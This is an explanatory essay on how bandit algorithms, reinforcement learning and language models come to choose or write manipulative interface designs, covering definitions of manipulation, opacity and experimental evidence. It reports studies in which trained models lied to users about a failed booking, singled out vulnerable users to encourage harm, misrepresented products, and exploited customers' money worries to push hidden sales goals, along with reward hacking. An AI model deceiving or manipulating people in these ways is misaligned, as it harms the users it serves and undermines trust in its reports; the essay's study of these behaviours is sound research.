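# The black-box problem in AI systems that choose manipulative interface designs

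## What does it mean for a learned system to choose a manipulative design, and in what sense is it a black box?

A dark pattern is an interface design that deceives, pressures or steers people into choices they would not otherwise make. Harry Brignull, a user experience designer, coined the term in 2010, when it was natural to assume that a person had designed each one. Many websites and apps now let software make the final choice of design. People prepare several versions of a button, a prompt or a cancellation page, and a learned system (a program that takes its rule from data instead of from a programmer's instructions) picks which version to show each visitor in order to increase sales, sign-ups or time spent. If it picks a deceptive version for some visitors, there may be nobody at the company who decided they should see it or who knows that they do.

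Manipulation sounds like something only a person with a purpose can do, so it is unclear whether the word applies to a learned system. There is also the practical problem of who can find out what the system does.

### Dark patterns and choice architecture

Some dark patterns are familiar to online shoppers. A hotel site shows a countdown for an offer that does not expire. A checkout page has the box for an optional extra already ticked. A subscription that is quick to start can be cancelled only through a long series of menus, which is what the Norwegian Consumer Council and other consumer groups complained about in Amazon's Prime service. *Dark Patterns, Enforcement, and the Emerging Digital Design Acquis* (Leiser and Santos, 2024) includes that complaint among the many cases it collects from European regulators and consumer bodies. Brignull's catalogue lists twelve types, including "confirmshaming",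 which uses shame to steer a choice, as when the button for declining a discount reads "No thanks, I like paying more". He has since replaced "dark" with "deceptive" because of the negative associations of "dark", as *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon* (2026) recounts. Both terms remain in use, along with "manipulative design".

All of these work on what the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called choice architecture, which is how options are presented to the person choosing, including their order, their wording, the default and the effort each one takes. In their standard example, people in a cafeteria tend to take the food within easiest reach, so whoever arranges the counter influences what they eat, whether they mean to or not. A "nudge" is a change to the arrangement that predictably shifts behaviour without removing any options or changing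 prices much. Nudges can help the people choosing, as when fruit is put in front of cake, or help somebody else at their expense.

One definition, which *Beyond Dark Patterns* (2023) takes from Arunesh Mathur and colleagues, is that a dark pattern modifies the standard choice architecture to the user's disadvantage by manipulating the information or choices available. The paper notes a weakness in this definition, which is that someone has to decide what the standard is. If a shop has one checkout page, a critic can compare it with those of other shops. But a service that assembles the page afresh for each visitor may have no standard version, so the critic needs another baseline, such as what visitors would choose if the page were plain.

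### Persuasion, coercion and hidden influence

Plenty of interface design tries to change people's minds, and much of it is unobjectionable. The usual distinction is between persuasion, which is acceptable, and manipulation, which is not. To explain it, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, imagine a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work late. She can persuade them by arguing that summer shoppers stay out longer, so late hours mean more commission, or by offering overtime pay. In both cases the staff see what she is doing and can say no. If she threatens to fire them, she is coercing them, because she has removed every acceptable alternative, but they still understand their situation and could explain afterwards why they gave in.

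Manipulation differs from both because it influences a decision in a way the person is not aware of, or could not easily become aware of. It usually exploits some weakness in how people decide. If the manager has no authority to fire anyone but makes the threat anyway, that is deception, which this account treats as a kind of manipulation. Manipulation can also use true statements. When drivers tried to log off, Uber's app told some of them that they were ten dollars short of a round-looking earnings figure. The figure was arbitrary, and the message exploited a well-documented tendency to fixate on goals. Manipulation does not have to be targeted on this account, but targeting makes it worse because a message fitted to one person's weakness is more likely to work.

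Sunstein thinks hiddenness is too hard to pin down to serve as a definition of manipulation. He asks whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them effective. Susser and colleagues answer that ordinary people can guess well enough why the warnings are there, but that the influence would be hidden if it turned out that the alcohol lobby had paid for them. Other philosophers hold that manipulation can happen in plain view, and give the blatant guilt trip as an example. Confirmshaming is a blatant guilt trip, so if manipulation must be hidden, confirmshaming is a dark pattern but not manipulation. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) more or less accepts this result when it allows that some dark patterns openly inconvenience people instead of hiding their purpose.

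Researchers also disagree about the harm manipulation does. Susser and colleagues hold that it always damages autonomy, the capacity to decide for reasons one recognises as one's own, even when it leaves the person better off. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who alleges a loss of autonomy has to show it empirically. Their objection does not change the definition of manipulation, but it means that identifying a manipulative design and identifying a harmed user are separate tasks.

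### Can there be manipulation without a manipulator?

Susser and colleagues count hidden influence as manipulation only when somebody intends it to be hidden, a condition that is awkward to apply to a learned system. They reason that people know things outside their awareness affect what they do, but don't expect deliberate meddling. *DECEPTICON* (2025), a study of how dark patterns affect AI agents that browse the web, includes a similar condition in its definition of "dark pattern" to distinguish dark patterns from clumsy design.

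Suppose a system has learned from results that a certain group of visitors give up cancelling when the cancel link is small and grey. Nobody set out to hide the link from those people, but the page does to them just what a deliberately deceptive page would do. The system also keeps showing the page *because* it stops people cancelling, which is an important difference from an accident. It therefore seems wrong to class the page as an accident, alongside badly designed tax forms, as a strict reading of the definitions would.

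One solution is to define manipulative design by its effect. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) defines dark patterns as designs that "covertly or overtly" make people do what they otherwise would not. This definition applies regardless of who or what selected the design, but it also covers much ordinary advertising unless it also requires that the influence deceive, pressure or work against the user.

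Susser and colleagues offer another way out. They note that manipulation is a "success concept", meaning that, like deceiving and unlike lying, it has happened only if it worked. Proving that it worked on a particular person may be impossible, so they turn to "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. They introduced the idea to deal with missing evidence about victims, but it also helps when intentions are missing. One can ask whether a reasonable company should have expected a system rewarded for retaining subscriptions, with a few obstructive pages among its options, to end up showing those pages. The answer will often be yes. This moves the question of purpose from the software to the people who set it up, though the law may not do the same.

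### From the nudge to the system that picks nudges

The best-known name for automated choice architecture comes from the legal scholar Karen Yeung. Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, compares a speed hump with the navigation function of Google Maps. Both influence drivers without compelling them. The hump is the same for everybody, so it slows ambulances as well as speeding motorists. Google Maps gives a driver who ignores an instruction a new one, based on the car's position and live traffic. Yeung describes data flowing in three directions. The system adjusts the choices it offers a person in response to their behaviour, sends data back to the choice architect for other uses, and adjusts the choices again in light of trends across all users. Scale is also a concern, since a hump affects a car or two at a time, while one change at Facebook can affect millions of people at once.

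Mills (2022), in *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, thinks the concept is sound but loosely defined. He defines hypernudges as "systems of nudges which change over time and in response to feedback", because they differ from ordinary nudges in how fast the influence changes and how much feedback drives the change. He argues that personalisation cannot be the distinguishing feature, because people personalise ordinary nudges by quite crude means. In one American study, a short script was enough to tailor text messages to how far school students had got with their financial aid forms. Mills is less convinced that hypernudges have to be hidden. Several experiments have found that ordinary nudges still work when people know about them, although he knew of no such test for hypernudges.

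Because hypernudges are systems, they can keep influencing a person as they move through a service, whereas a speed hump affects a driver only at one spot. Often the only complete way to opt out of a hypernudge is to leave the service. Someone cancelling a subscription might decline a discount, then see a list of benefits they are about to lose, then get an offer to pause instead. Each of these pages could pass inspection alone. Any manipulation may lie in the sequence, and in how it depends on what the person did a moment earlier.

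An "autonomous choice architect" is a system that arranges users' choices without a person approving each arrangement. In a deliberately simple view, any choice architect, human or otherwise, selects the design it expects to best serve a given objective from a set of possible designs. Let *x* be what the company knows about a user, *D* the set of available designs, and *r* the reward, meaning the outcome the company wants more of. The system shows the design *d* in *D* with the highest expected reward, E[*r* | *x*, *d*]. It must estimate this reward from experience, using A/B tests (which show different versions at random and compare the results) or contextual bandits (which learn by trial and error which version suits which kind of user). The learned rule for choosing *d* given *x* is called the policy.

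A learned system "chooses" a manipulative design when the menu contains such a design, or pieces that add up to one, and the estimated reward for showing it to this user is the highest. The system needs no concept of deception. The expression does not distinguish a visitor who stays because the offer is good from one who stays because the exit is hard to find, unless someone has written that difference into the reward. People still decide what goes on the menu, what counts as reward and which facts about users the system receives, but the system selects which page each person sees.

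### Four kinds of opacity

"Black box" is used loosely for several different conditions. For the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys, a process is opaque or transparent *to someone*. It is transparent to a person who can break it down into steps and check each one, so the same system can be transparent to one party and opaque to another.

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the machine "thinks"* separated three sources of opacity in machine learning: companies keep things secret, most people lack the skill to read code and models, and models with very many variables work in ways that human reasoning cannot follow. Personalised interfaces add a fourth, because each user sees only their own version. These sources of opacity affect different people.

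| Source of opacity | User | Outside researcher | Regulator | The company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | In the dark | In the dark | In the dark until it obtains records | Informed |
| Lack of technical skill | Usually in the dark | Usually able to follow | Depends on its staff | Engineers can follow; managers and lawyers may not |
| Model too complex for human reasoning | In the dark | In the dark | In the dark | In the dark, engineers included |
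| Each user sees one version | Sees one version | Sees what test accounts receive | Same as the researcher, until it obtains records | Can see every version, if it keeps logs |

Secrecy is the simplest of these. Yeung notes that trade secrecy typically protects the algorithms behind hypernudges, and companies can also keep the reward and the results of past tests secret. Most users presumably realise that a large platform is out to make money, but they have much less idea what follows from a particular click.

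Disclosure would end the secrecy but leave the other problems unsolved. Mills considers a proposal to let users set the weights in a feed's ranking formula, so that a post's score might be *A* times its number of likes plus *B* times its recency plus *C* times its similarity to things the user liked before. The arithmetic is simple, but the formula doesn't specify how the platform measures similarity or what recency is relative to. Real systems are also far larger. In 2013, Facebook's engineering manager for the News Feed put the number of variables at up to 100,000. A year later, a journalist's regression suggested that five of them explained 75 per cent of the variation. Mills doubts that the regression would withstand a statistician's scrutiny and uses the two figures only as outer bounds. Even if the regression were right, a short summary that fits most users could miss the group that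 matters, the small number on whom a manipulative design works.

Complexity is also the only entry in the table that prevents the company's own engineers from understanding the system. Leiser and Santos rank manipulative patterns by how easy they are to detect, not by how much harm they do. Nagging and pre-ticked boxes are "visible", buried or confusing terms are "darker", and the "darkest" patterns are in the system's architecture. Some of these are in machine-learning systems that change in ways neither users nor developers can predict. Detecting the darkest patterns, they say, takes insider information, and among roughly 118 regulatory decisions up to January 2023 they found none that specifically dealt with them. They divide this group into "deterministic" patterns, which an outside auditor could still inspect, and "stochastic" ones, which can give different outputs for the same input.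 This division is less helpful, because randomness and opacity are different properties. A company can fully understand an A/B test that assigns pages at random, while a large neural network can return the same page every time for reasons nobody can state.

The menu of designs may become hard to inspect, like the policy that chooses from it. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys Opacity, Reverse Engineering and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026) predicts that as organisations put language models into their design and production processes, the models will replace steps that people could once survey. A company whose designers wrote six cancellation pages can read all six, but if a language model continually writes new variants, someone has to make a point of reading them.

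Personalised interfaces are opaque in a way that others are not, because each user sees only the version chosen for them. When a shop hangs a misleading sign in its window, every customer sees it, and one suspicious customer can warn the others. Susser and colleagues observe that personalising experiences means losing shared ones. Applied to interfaces, this means that a user who meets an obstructive cancellation page cannot tell whether everyone gets it, and a user who gets the plain page has no reason to think anything is wrong. A simple policy, such as "show the countdown to people who have hesitated twice before", would be just as hard for them to notice as a complicated one.

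Engineers inside the company may be unable to say why the model showed one customer the obstructive page. But if they have kept an experiment log of which versions the system tried, on whom and with what result, they can still find out how many customers saw that page, who they were and how many gave up.

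## How does a system arrive at a manipulative design that nobody specified?

When a company runs an ordinary A/B test on its pages, a manipulative version can win. Someone has to write both versions, but nobody has to decide that the company should keep customers through guilt or a hard-to-find link. If one version happens to work that way and brings in more money, the company adopts it.

People have less to specify as software takes over more of this procedure. Software can determine when testing stops, which visitors get which version, what order the pages come in and, most recently, what the pages contain.

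### From the A/B test to the contextual bandit

An A/B test gives half the visitors the worse page until the test ends. Bandit algorithms reduce this waste by moving visitors towards the better page as results come in. They are named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to divide a limited number of pulls between trying them out and playing the one that looks best. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) lists web design among the standard applications, with the font colour or page layout as the action and the number of clicks as the reward. For systems that try to turn visitors into customers, *Enhancing Evolutionary Conversion Rate Optimization via Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (2018) uses a simpler reward of 1 if the visitor converts and 0 if not.

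A contextual bandit also takes account of who the visitor is. It repeats four steps:

1. Observe the visitor's features *x*, such as how long they have subscribed and whether they have opened the cancellation page before.
2. Choose a version *a* with probability π(*a* | *x*), where π is the policy.
3. Receive the reward *r*, for instance 1 if the visitor keeps the subscription and 0 if they cancel.
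4. Update π so that versions which have earned more from similar visitors become more likely.

The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected reward:

J(π) = Σₓ P(*x*) Σₐ π(*a* | *x*) E[*r* | *x*, *a*]

Here P(*x*) is the share of visitors with features *x*. Each visit gives the system information only about the version it showed, so step 2 involves chance. A common method is to show the version that seems best so far most of the time and a random one otherwise. With only a few types of visitor, step 4 can simply keep a running average of the reward for each version and type. With hundreds of features, engineers instead fit a model that predicts the reward.

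A system could show some customers many more experimental pages than others. *An Opportunistic Bandit Approach for User Interface Experimentation* (Bouacida, Pande and Liu, 2020) uses data from a real online retailer to test a bandit algorithm in which the loss from showing a worse page depends on the customer's features. The algorithm experiments more where that loss is smaller.

A system can also assemble a page from parts instead of choosing among finished pages. *An Efficient Bandit Algorithm for Realtime Multivariate Optimization* (Hill, Nassif and colleagues, 2018) breaks a page into separate decisions and models how the parts affect one another. In a test at Amazon on a message promoting one of the company's services, conversions after a week were 21% higher than with the median layout. Hill, Nassif and colleagues add that the method extends to personalised layouts. Nothing suggests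 that the winning message was deceptive. But a page with five slots and four options for each has 1,024 possible versions, so a designer might approve a warm headline, a large "Keep my benefits" button and a small grey link on separate occasions without ever seeing all three on one page.

### A cancellation page

The numbers in this example are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any system of this kind. Suppose 1,000 subscribers come to cancel. A plain cancellation page keeps 10% of them. A guilt-inducing page, which dwells on everything and everyone the subscriber would leave behind, keeps 30% of the 200 who are hesitant but only 8% of the other 800, who find it irritating.

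| Policy | Hesitant people kept (of 200) | Others kept (of 800) | Total kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain page for everyone | 20 | 80 | 100 (10%) |
| Guilt page for everyone | 60 | 64 | 124 (12.4%) |
| Guilt page for the hesitant, plain page for the rest | 60 | 80 | 140 (14%) |

A uniform A/B test favours the guilt page, by 12.4% to 10%. A contextual bandit finds the better policy in the bottom row, which shows the page to only one-fifth of people and still retains the same 40 hesitant people who would otherwise have left. The 800 people most likely to be annoyed by the page, and perhaps to complain about it, never see it.

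The system does not need a label for hesitancy. It needs only some feature, or combination of features, that goes along with it. Take any group of visitors the system can tell apart, and let *q* be the share of them who are hesitant. The guilt page earns more from that group when

0.30*q* + 0.08(1 − *q*) > 0.10,

which holds when *q* is above 1/11, or about 9%. So if the features are poor, the policy will show the guilt page to groups in which most people are not hesitant at all. If the features are good, it will aim the page more narrowly and earn more from it.

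The result is more worrying when the susceptible group is small. Suppose only 5% of the leavers are hesitant. The guilt page then keeps 9.1% of leavers overall, so it loses the A/B test and the company drops it. A contextual policy with the same two pages would keep showing it to the hesitant 5% and retain 11% overall. A manager who remembers that the guilt page did worse on average could wrongly assume that the system doesn't use it.

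### Where harm to the user would have to enter

The bandit records a 1 for each of the 40 people whom the guilt page stops from cancelling, including those who will spend months paying for something they had decided to give up.

Let *h*(*x*, *a*) be the expected harm to a visitor with features *x* from seeing version *a*. J(π) does not include this harm unless somebody adds it to the reward, for example by replacing *r* with *r* − λ*h*, where λ is the amount of retained custom the company would give up to avoid one unit of harm. In the example, the guilt page has an advantage of 0.20 with hesitant visitors. The policy switches them to the plain page only if λ times the extra harm from the guilt page is more than 0.20, which cannot happen if λ is zero.

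Harm can also affect the reward indirectly, when it leads to something the company measures. Refund requests and complaints cost money, and a reward that subtracts those costs will penalise some manipulative pages. But the reward misses anything that happens after measurement stops. If it depends on whether someone still subscribes after 30 days, a customer who leaves in disgust in the fourth month counts as a success. Measuring *h* directly is harder than counting cancellations, because it requires finding out what people would have wanted without the pressure.

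A company can also remove the guilt page from the options the system can choose. This works whatever the reward is, as long as someone has recognised that the page is manipulative and the system cannot build something similar from the remaining parts.

### Reinforcement learning and sequences of pages

The bandit treats each visit to a page as a separate gamble. Reinforcement learning, the wider family to which bandits belong, can also deal with a series of choices in which each one affects what comes next. It looks for the policy with the highest expected total

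Σₜ γᵗ *r*ₜ,

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away still counts for a little over a third of its value.

Reinforcement learning can therefore credit an early screen for what happens later. In the cancellation sequence described earlier, the list of lost benefits might persuade almost nobody to stay by itself but make people more willing to accept the offer to pause. A bandit that scores each screen separately would discard the list, while reinforcement learning could keep it. Scoring later outcomes could also help the user, because the scored period may now include a customer's angry departure.

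Pandey (2026), in *Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces*, suggests that reinforcement learning could time prompts for moments when users are tired or distracted. This is possible if the input features contain some trace of tiredness, but the paper does not show a system learning to do it.

### When a language model writes the page

When a system chooses from a fixed menu of pages, the outcome can be no worse than the worst page on the menu. This limit largely disappears when a language model writes the versions. *A Reinforcement-Learning-Enhanced LLM Framework for Automated A/B Testing in Personalized Marketing* (Feng, Dai and Gao, 2025) describes such a pipeline. A language model writes versions A and B of marketing content from a user profile, a second component picks one, and the system uses clicks and conversions to improve both the prompts and the picking. Feng, Dai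 and Gao tested it on a log of past advertising clicks, so the paper is more useful as a description of the pipeline than as evidence of how people respond to one.

Larger companies are working on whole pages. *PageLLM* (2025) turns users' implicit feedback into training signals for a language model that lays out pages of products, and reports an online A/B test with 10 million users. *GenPage* (2026) describes a model that constructs Netflix's homepage, and a plan to train it further with reinforcement learning. Engineers would first train a reward model to predict how well any generated page would do, so that they don't have to show it to a user, and then adjust the generator to score well on those predictions. Neither system is designed to produce dark patterns, and both mainly choose which items to show and where.

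*GenPage* proposes a safeguard against "reward hacking", which here means finding pages that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. The engineers would keep generated pages close to the kind that the existing system produces, where the predictions are most reliable. This is sensible, but it doesn't address manipulative pages that really do make people stay longer, because the reward model is right about those.

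A language model can also produce a manipulative page without any reward from users. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) calls imitation of manipulative behaviour in internet data the simplest way for manipulation to arise in language models, and discusses training on human approval as another source. An imitated design will tend to appear for everyone who gives the model a similar prompt, and a company may be able to remove it by changing the prompt or the model. A design learned from reward depends on what worked on that company's users, so it may appear for only a few of them, and it can come back after the company removes it because the reward is still there.

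### Designs that models bring with them

The evidence for the imitation route comes from people asking models for web pages. In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024) had 20 participants use ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, to build a page for an invented shoe shop. Each participant asked for a basic page, then made two further requests to serve a business goal, such as getting more people to buy the shop's own shoe. The researchers excluded sessions in which participants named a design element or used words like "force", so that the design decisions would be ChatGPT's. Six of the 20 first drafts contained a deceptive pattern. After the two business requests, all 20 pages did, with an average of five and a maximum of nine. Discounts, limited-time messages and testimonials from nonexistent customers were among the most common. Only four participants expressed concern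 about the results.

In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) prompted the models directly, without participants. They asked GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3 for 15 common parts of an online shop and had interaction designers inspect the 1,080 results. The designers found at least one deceptive design in 55.8% of the results. The rate was 5.6% for search panels, 81.9% for membership cancellation pages and 100% for banners advertising deals. Adding a list of business goals to the prompt, such as maximising revenue and time on the site, raised the overall rate from 52.5% to 68.3%. Adding a list of usability rules instead lowered it from 52.5% to 46.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

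These rates depend on a broad definition of deception. About a fifth of the instances involved colour, such as a red button described in the model's explanation as a way to create urgency, and a stricter definition would give lower rates. But some of the cancellation pages offered a "Pause Membership" button and no way to cancel, which almost any definition would count as deceptive.

It is less certain that the models copied these designs from the web. Chen and colleagues compared their results with an earlier survey of about 11,000 shopping sites. Social pressure and urgency made up 91% of the instances on those sites but 14% of those in the generated components. Visual steering and hidden information made up 5.6% on the sites and 63.2% in the components. If the models were simply reproducing what shops do, we would expect these proportions to be closer. The comparison is rough, because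 the survey covered complete working sites, while Chen and colleagues examined isolated components without scripts. Still, both studies of generated designs only infer that the models learned them from training data, as neither traced a design to its source.

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence & Conversational Agents*, a review of 28 studies, Zinke-Wehlmann takes the ChatGPT result as a sign that training data may encode deceptive practices and that optimisation may reinforce them. The ChatGPT study supports the first claim better than the second, because ChatGPT was given a goal but no information about customer behaviour, so it could draw only on what it already associated with selling.

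Asking for honest designs helped only somewhat. In a follow-up with two of the models and six types of component, Chen and colleagues found deceptive designs in 54.2% of components under the neutral prompt. The rate was 48.6% when the prompt said to avoid deceptive or manipulative patterns, and 38.9% under the best prompt, a list of human values such as autonomy and informed consent. With samples this small, the differences between prompts were not statistically significant.

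All of these models are now well behind the best available. In *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?* (June 2026), Lin proposes an audit of the tools people now use to build interfaces from plain-language descriptions. Lin plans to collect 600 designs under neutral, business-minded, creative and openly manipulative prompts, and to weight each dark pattern by severity, from 1 for a nagging pop-up to 5 for direct financial or legal harm. There are no results yet. The weighting would help with the problem of the red button, which counts as much as a missing cancel option in a simple tally.

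### Designs learned from reward

The most informative experiment on the reward route concerns conversation, not page design. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round of conversations, they trained the model towards the replies users liked and away from those they disliked, then ran another round with the updated model.

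The model had been through safety training and behaved well at the start in nearly all of the scenarios, and nobody gave it harmful replies to choose from. But its replies varied at random, and training made the variants that got better ratings more common. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one scenario, the model had to book a trip with a tool that returned an error the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

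The researchers then made only some of the users "gameable", meaning they would reward the model for encouraging something harmful, such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. As with the cancellation page, the reward is highest when each group is treated differently. The background descriptions of gameable users hinted that they were gullible, which may have made them easier to recognise, but the researchers report that targeting still emerged without that hint.

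Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of it. Having another model filter out harmful conversations before each round of training worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, the filter stopped the model from lying, but the model began to talk users out of their trips instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A company that bans one dark pattern but keeps the same reward might see something similar. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity barely detected the change, and when 2% of users were gameable, they showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

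The main weakness is that the researchers created the gameable users themselves. They showed that a model will learn to find such users during training if they exist. They argue plausibly that a small minority of real users would give this kind of feedback, but the experiment did not test this. They found the same effect in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, thinking that longer ones might make manipulation worse, but training became unstable and harm did not increase much. The experiment therefore gives little support to the worry about long manipulative sequences.

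El and Zou (2025) tested a more commercial setting in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had two small models write sales pitches for real products, asked simulated customers which of two pitches they preferred, and trained the models on the preferred pitches. The customers saw only the pitches, so false claims carried no penalty. Misrepresentation of the product became more common in both models but remained rare, rising from 2.28% of pitches to at most 2.60% in Llama and from 0.91% to at most 1.43% in Qwen. The abstract pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods.

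The link between lying and selling is also weaker than the title suggests. The training method that most increased Qwen's misrepresentation barely raised how often its pitches won. Llama's pitches did improve, and when El and Zou showed pairs to real people, 56% preferred the trained version. This shows that training on simulated customers can produce text that works on real ones, but not that the false claims made it work.

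*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models by putting a hidden sales goal into the instructions of 15 customer-service assistants. The customer messages were written in matched pairs. For example, one message said that money was extremely tight and the other said that money was no issue. Without a goal, one assistant recommended a $420 refund every time. When told to promote a $150 voucher, it used the customer's money troubles as a reason to take the voucher. Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the goal, and 12 used distress or money worries to do so. Among the nine open models, saying that money was tight raised the rate of exploitation by 10.4 percentage points over the matched message. The rise was 21.6 points for the newest Gemini model tested, while GPT-6.1-sol pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies.

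These assistants were following an instruction, and nobody rewarded them for what worked. The study therefore shows that current models can turn a customer's weakness into a sales argument as soon as someone gives them a goal, and rewards could then reinforce that behavior. GPT-6.1-sol's restraint is encouraging, but we can't infer from it how the model would behave after training on sales, because the Llama model that Williams and colleagues started with was also well behaved.

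## What is known about such systems in real use, and how strongly do they affect people?

Researchers have measured the effects of fixed dark patterns, which every visitor sees, in experiments with thousands of people. There is much less evidence on systems that learn which design to show each person. Some companies have described learned systems that choose messages and layouts for real users, and outsiders have found manipulative messages in services that may well use such systems. But none of the studies described here traces a deployed system from its reward to a manipulative design and then to the people that design influenced. Concern about learned systems therefore rests mostly on companies' incentives and the methods they are known to have.

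### How well fixed dark patterns work

The best-known experiment appears in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021). American adults were told that they had been signed up for an identity-protection service and could decline it. The service was fictitious, so nobody paid for it. When the page offered a plain choice between accepting and declining, 11.3% accepted. A mild dark pattern, which recommended accepting and added steps to declining, raised this to 25.8%. An aggressive version with more screens to get through raised it to 41.9%.

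The aggressive design annoyed people, while the mild one often went unnoticed and worked better on people with less education than on people with more. A system rewarded only for sign-ups would choose the aggressive design. If the reward also included a penalty for complaints, the system might choose the mild one, which would be harder to discover.

A rise in sign-ups does not prove manipulation, because a clearer page or a better offer can also cause it. A 2022 behavioural study for the European Commission therefore compared people's choices with their own stated preferences. *The transaction test* (Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers first asked 7,430 people in six EU countries how much keeping their data private was worth to them, on a scale that ended at "5 euros or more". They then offered each person two entertainment packages, one of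 which was cheaper but sold the buyer's data. The discount was always €2.50 less than the value the person had put on privacy, so anyone who chose the cheaper package contradicted their own answer and earned 50 cents instead of the €5 paid for a consistent choice.

One group of participants saw a plain page, and a second saw a page that hid the information about data behind three dots. A third saw a page with an emotional message telling them not to waste time looking for something to watch, and a fourth saw the same message with a picture matched to their personality. The researchers paid half of the participants to explain their choice, which slowed them down, and gave the other half a bonus that shrank with every second they took.

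| | Paid to explain | Paid to hurry |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent choices on the plain page | 37.8% | 45.5% |
| Added by hidden information | 12.3 points | 5.8 points |
| Added by the emotional message | 6.0 points | 4.2 points (may be chance) |
| Added by the message with a matched picture | 9.8 points | 5.5 points |

Even on the plain page, more than a third of people chose against their stated preference, so the task was evidently difficult. The hurried group stood in for "vulnerable" consumers. *A rise in unfair online commercial practices in the European Union*, a summary from UOC, the Catalan university whose researcher led the study, notes that vulnerable consumers exposed to dark patterns were more likely to make inconsistent decisions (50.9% against 47.2%). Those figures are totals, and the dark patterns increased the rate of inconsistent decisions less in the hurried group. Bogliacino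 and colleagues suspect that many of the people a dark pattern would have tricked were already deciding inconsistently because they were hurried.

The researchers also tested a remedy, a page that summarised the choice and asked people to confirm it. The page made no reliable difference, even when it told people that the seller had used their data to personalise the offer.

In a second, smaller experiment, Bogliacino and colleagues assigned each participant a value for privacy instead of asking how much they valued it. Hiding information raised inconsistent choices from 36% to 79%. A manipulative layout with emotional wording and a coloured button raised inconsistent choices by 18 percentage points when it promoted the worse package and lowered them by 15 when it promoted the better one. A test that measured only whether the layout changed behaviour would have flagged both versions.

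Some dark patterns work much better than others. For *SusBench* (2026), Guo, Wolfe and colleagues inserted dark patterns into real shopping, travel and media sites and watched 29 people use them. Most participants did not realise that the researchers had added anything. They avoided pre-ticked options, trick wording and hidden information less than half the time, but avoided confirmshaming and fake social proof more than 85% of the time. These rates are rough because there were so few participants, but they fit the Commission's finding that hiding a fact worked better than an emotional appeal.

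### How much of the effect survives scrutiny

The wider research on nudges gives some reason to distrust reports of large effects. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled more than 200 studies and found that nudges shifted behaviour by an average of 0.43 standard deviations, a moderate effect. But studies that find an effect are easier to publish, so published averages tend to be too high. Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same studies in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and found a corrected average of 0.04, which is close to zero.

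This correction does not apply directly to dark patterns. Most of the pooled nudges were meant to help people, and their designers did not usually hide a price or make refusing laborious. The Commission's experiment is also less exposed to publication bias than most, because the researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. In an earlier draft of their paper, *Testing for Manipulation*, Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues estimated effects of 0.13 to 0.26 standard deviations on unhurried participants. This range is well above Maier's corrected average but well below the original average. It is probably a better guide to ordinary dark patterns than the near-quadrupling that Luguri and Strahilevitz found with their aggressive version, although a very obstructive cancellation page may have an effect closer to theirs.

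Other researchers replied to Maier and colleagues that nudges vary too much for a single average to mean much. A small average can hide a large effect on a few people. The guilt page described earlier, for example, lost its A/B test but still worked on 5% of subscribers. Whether real systems can profit from such a minority depends on whether they can predict who will respond, which a small average doesn't show.

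A company that tests hundreds of design variants can discard the ones that fail. Some of the variants it keeps will have won by luck, but on average they should still affect people more strongly than the designs researchers pick for published experiments.

### Does fitting the design to the person add much?

The strongest claims for personalisation come from advertising. In field experiments, Sandra Matz and colleagues (2017) showed Facebook users advertisements written for extroverts or introverts. They reported up to 50% more purchases when the advertisement matched the audience's personality. But Facebook's own software helped decide which people in each audience saw which advertisement, so the groups may have differed in other ways. This makes it hard to know how much of the increase was due to the matching.

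The Commission's study based its personality matching on this work but is the more trustworthy comparison because it assigned people to conditions at random. Participants who scored as extroverts saw a picture of friends having fun in front of the television, while introverts saw a person of their own gender relaxing in front of it. Adding the picture to the emotional message raised inconsistent choices by a further 3.8 points among unhurried participants, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.123), and by only about 1.3 points among hurried participants.

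The experiment was too small to show whether personalisation adds to the message's effect. An extra 3.8 points would increase the message's 6.0-point effect by more than half, but the researchers had planned for effects of about 6 points and had roughly 460 people in each condition. Based on their reported statistics, the true addition could plausibly be anything from about −3 to +10 points. Confirming a 3.8-point difference by their own standard, an 80% chance of detection at the 10% significance level, would take about 1,500 people per version, which a large platform could recruit in minutes without telling anyone.

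Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret. The unpersonalised version had no picture, so the comparison can't separate the effect of matching the picture from the effect of having one. The unpersonalised message also included the line "We have prepared this personalized offer just for you", which may have given it some of the benefit of seeming personal.

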